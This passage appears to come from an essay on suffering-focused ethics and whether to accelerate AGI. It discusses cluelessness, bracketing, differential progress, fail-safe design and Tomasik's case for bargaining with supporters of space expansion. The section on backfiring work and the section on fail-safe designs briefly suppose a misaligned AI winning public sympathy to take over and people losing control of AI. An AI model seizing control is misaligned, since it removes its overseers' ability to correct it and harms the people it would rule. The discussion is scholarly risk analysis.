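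Vinding's essay shared second place in a competition on the EA Forum. The organisers had offered up to $50,000 for an answer strong enough to change the debate (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026, *Announcing*). *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred, 2026) reports that 76 essays were entered and that the judges withheld the large prize because none had significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is weak evidence that the replies fail, since all three judges had helped to develop the case for cluelessness. One judge found a flaw in the version of Vinding's measure that compares two actions directly. Adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse which one ranks higher. Vinding answered that this may be acceptable, and that his case doesn't depend on any particular formula.

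### Acting on nearer effects

People could also set aside the effects they can't weigh and act on the ones they can, which philosophers call bracketing. For example, a doctor who has no idea how curing a patient will affect the next million years still has a good reason to cure the patient.

The difficulty is deciding what to set aside. In one version, we consider each person separately and count only those for whom the better choice is clear. In another, we consider people in groups and go by the largest group for which there is a clear answer. The two versions can lead to opposite choices, and so can versions that divide the world by place or time instead of by person. DiGiovanni objects that any such grouping seems arbitrary. A judge in the competition was also pessimistic about getting advice from the most defensible versions, because even an ordinary donation may be clearly good for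 some people in the far future and clearly bad for others.

Bracketing helps less with acceleration than with medicine. If people count only human illness and poverty over the next few decades, earlier AGI looks good as long as the launch goes well. If they also count farmed animals, the answer depends on whether AGI ends animal farming or makes it cheaper, and if they count insects, it also depends on land use. These effects are near-term but still unclear. Bracketing works best for someone who counts only people alive today, and even then, waiting for years is sometimes the best choice in Bostrom's model.

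Vinding's measure roughly estimates how much a near-term benefit counts when the later effects are unknown. If AGI ten years sooner would certainly prevent 10 units of suffering on Earth, and estimates of its later effects ranged from 10,000 units prevented to 10,000 added, the degree of support for acceleration would be 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.001. The benefit would still be a reason to accelerate, but a very slight one.

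Another possibility is to wait for better tools. DiGiovanni thinks that sufficiently advanced AI might or might not find a way out of cluelessness. This is not necessarily a reason to hurry, because an AGI could not advise people on whether to delay AGI until it was too late to delay. The help would have to come from weaker systems before AGI, or from AGI in a world that had not yet locked in its values.

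### Choosing which work goes faster

Greaves has suggested a different response, which the philosopher Simon Friederich describes as choosing projects aimed at the long term from the start. For AI, this could mean focusing less on overall speed and more on the order of developments. Differential progress means speeding up work that makes AI safer or kinder relative to work that only makes it more powerful. Vinding's tentative candidates include making AI systems reliably cooperative, strengthening institutions for peaceful bargaining, and developing AI's ability to help research questions like this one.

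People can favour such work without knowing whether faster AI is good or bad, but only if the work doesn't change the speed by much. Suppose a research project achieves a tenth of the moral and scientific progress that an extra year before AGI would bring. On the invented figures used earlier for lock-in, a year of that progress reduces expected suffering by 0.02% of S, so the project reduces it by 0.002%. If a year's acceleration changes expected suffering by 0.5% of S in an unknown direction, bringing AGI forward by a day and a half changes it by about as much as the project does. A project that shares its results with AI companies, or trains people who go on to work for them, could easily bring AGI forward by that much.

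Work on values can backfire in other ways. DiGiovanni gives the example of a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, which could prevent their terrible treatment but might also help a misaligned AI gain people's sympathy and take over. That is a reason to choose projects with few side effects, such as finding out which animals and programs can suffer, over campaigns whose success would change who holds power.

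### Designs that fail less badly

Engineers can also try to limit the suffering that AI would cause if people lost control of it, for example by giving it fallback goals or surrogate goals, or by keeping a full description of human values out of it. These measures appeal to people who are unsure about speed because the measures would help whether AGI came early or late, provided that developers used them.

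Changes to AI design could affect expected suffering as much as accelerating AGI by a year. Suppose people have a 50% chance of losing control of AI, and a better design would reduce the suffering caused by uncontrolled AI by 1%. Expected suffering would then fall by 0.5% of what an uncontrolled AI would cause on average. If accelerating AGI by a year raises the chance of losing control by one percentage point, it would change expected suffering by that much only if one kind of AI, controlled or uncontrolled, caused at least 1.5 times as much suffering as the other.

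These designs could still do harm by making developers complacent. In the example, complacency would have to raise the chance of losing control from 50% to about 50.5% to cancel the benefit, even if human-controlled AI caused no suffering. If human-controlled AI caused as much suffering as uncontrolled AI, complacency couldn't cancel the benefit. But half a percentage point is a small increase, so developers would be sensible to treat such a design as a last resort and not as a reason to launch sooner.

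### Bargaining with supporters of expansion

Tomasik advises bargaining with supporters of expansion because stopping them would take extreme measures. The people who keep developing the technology will eventually hold most of the world's power, and most of them will want to expand. They could agree to safeguards such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations full of suffering.

The argument for a deal over outright opposition depends partly on the odds. Suppose opposition had a 1% chance of preventing expansion and all the suffering that would come with it, while a deal had a 30% chance of success and would remove a fifth of that suffering. In expectation, opposition would prevent 1% of the suffering and the deal would prevent 6%. Tomasik also estimates a roughly 30% chance that colonisation prevents more suffering than it causes. In that case, the deal would still be useful,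 but successful opposition would have been a mistake.

Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since both sides keep choosing what to fund and which policies to support. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to betray the other player, but they did retaliate. Tomasik likewise concludes that it is best to cooperate first and to stop for a while if the other side shows no concern for suffering. A deal could start small. For example, two donors about to fund opposing campaigns could instead give the money to a project they both support.

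If a few opponents of expansion became extreme, the public might also come to distrust anyone who talked about reducing future suffering. People have similarly used the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs, to smear critics of technology in general. Nearly everyone already dislikes suffering, and Tomasik doesn't want to lose that advantage. Tomasik also admits to initially resisting Carl Shulman's case for cooperation before accepting it.

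It is less obvious why supporters of expansion would agree, since if they are going to win anyway, they have little to fear from a small group of opponents. Tomasik's best answer is that many safeguards would require them to give up very little. For example, someone who wants to fill galaxies with happy people loses almost nothing by promising not to simulate miserable ones.

A deal to cooperate on AI is harder to keep than to make. Today's donors and companies can't bind whoever controls AI in fifty years, and a group that gains overwhelming power no longer needs to cooperate. The deal would be more reliable if people wrote its safeguards into AI systems and laws before anyone had that much power. An early AGI might leave too little time to do this, but a long delay would give a new group that never agreed to the deal time to take the lead.
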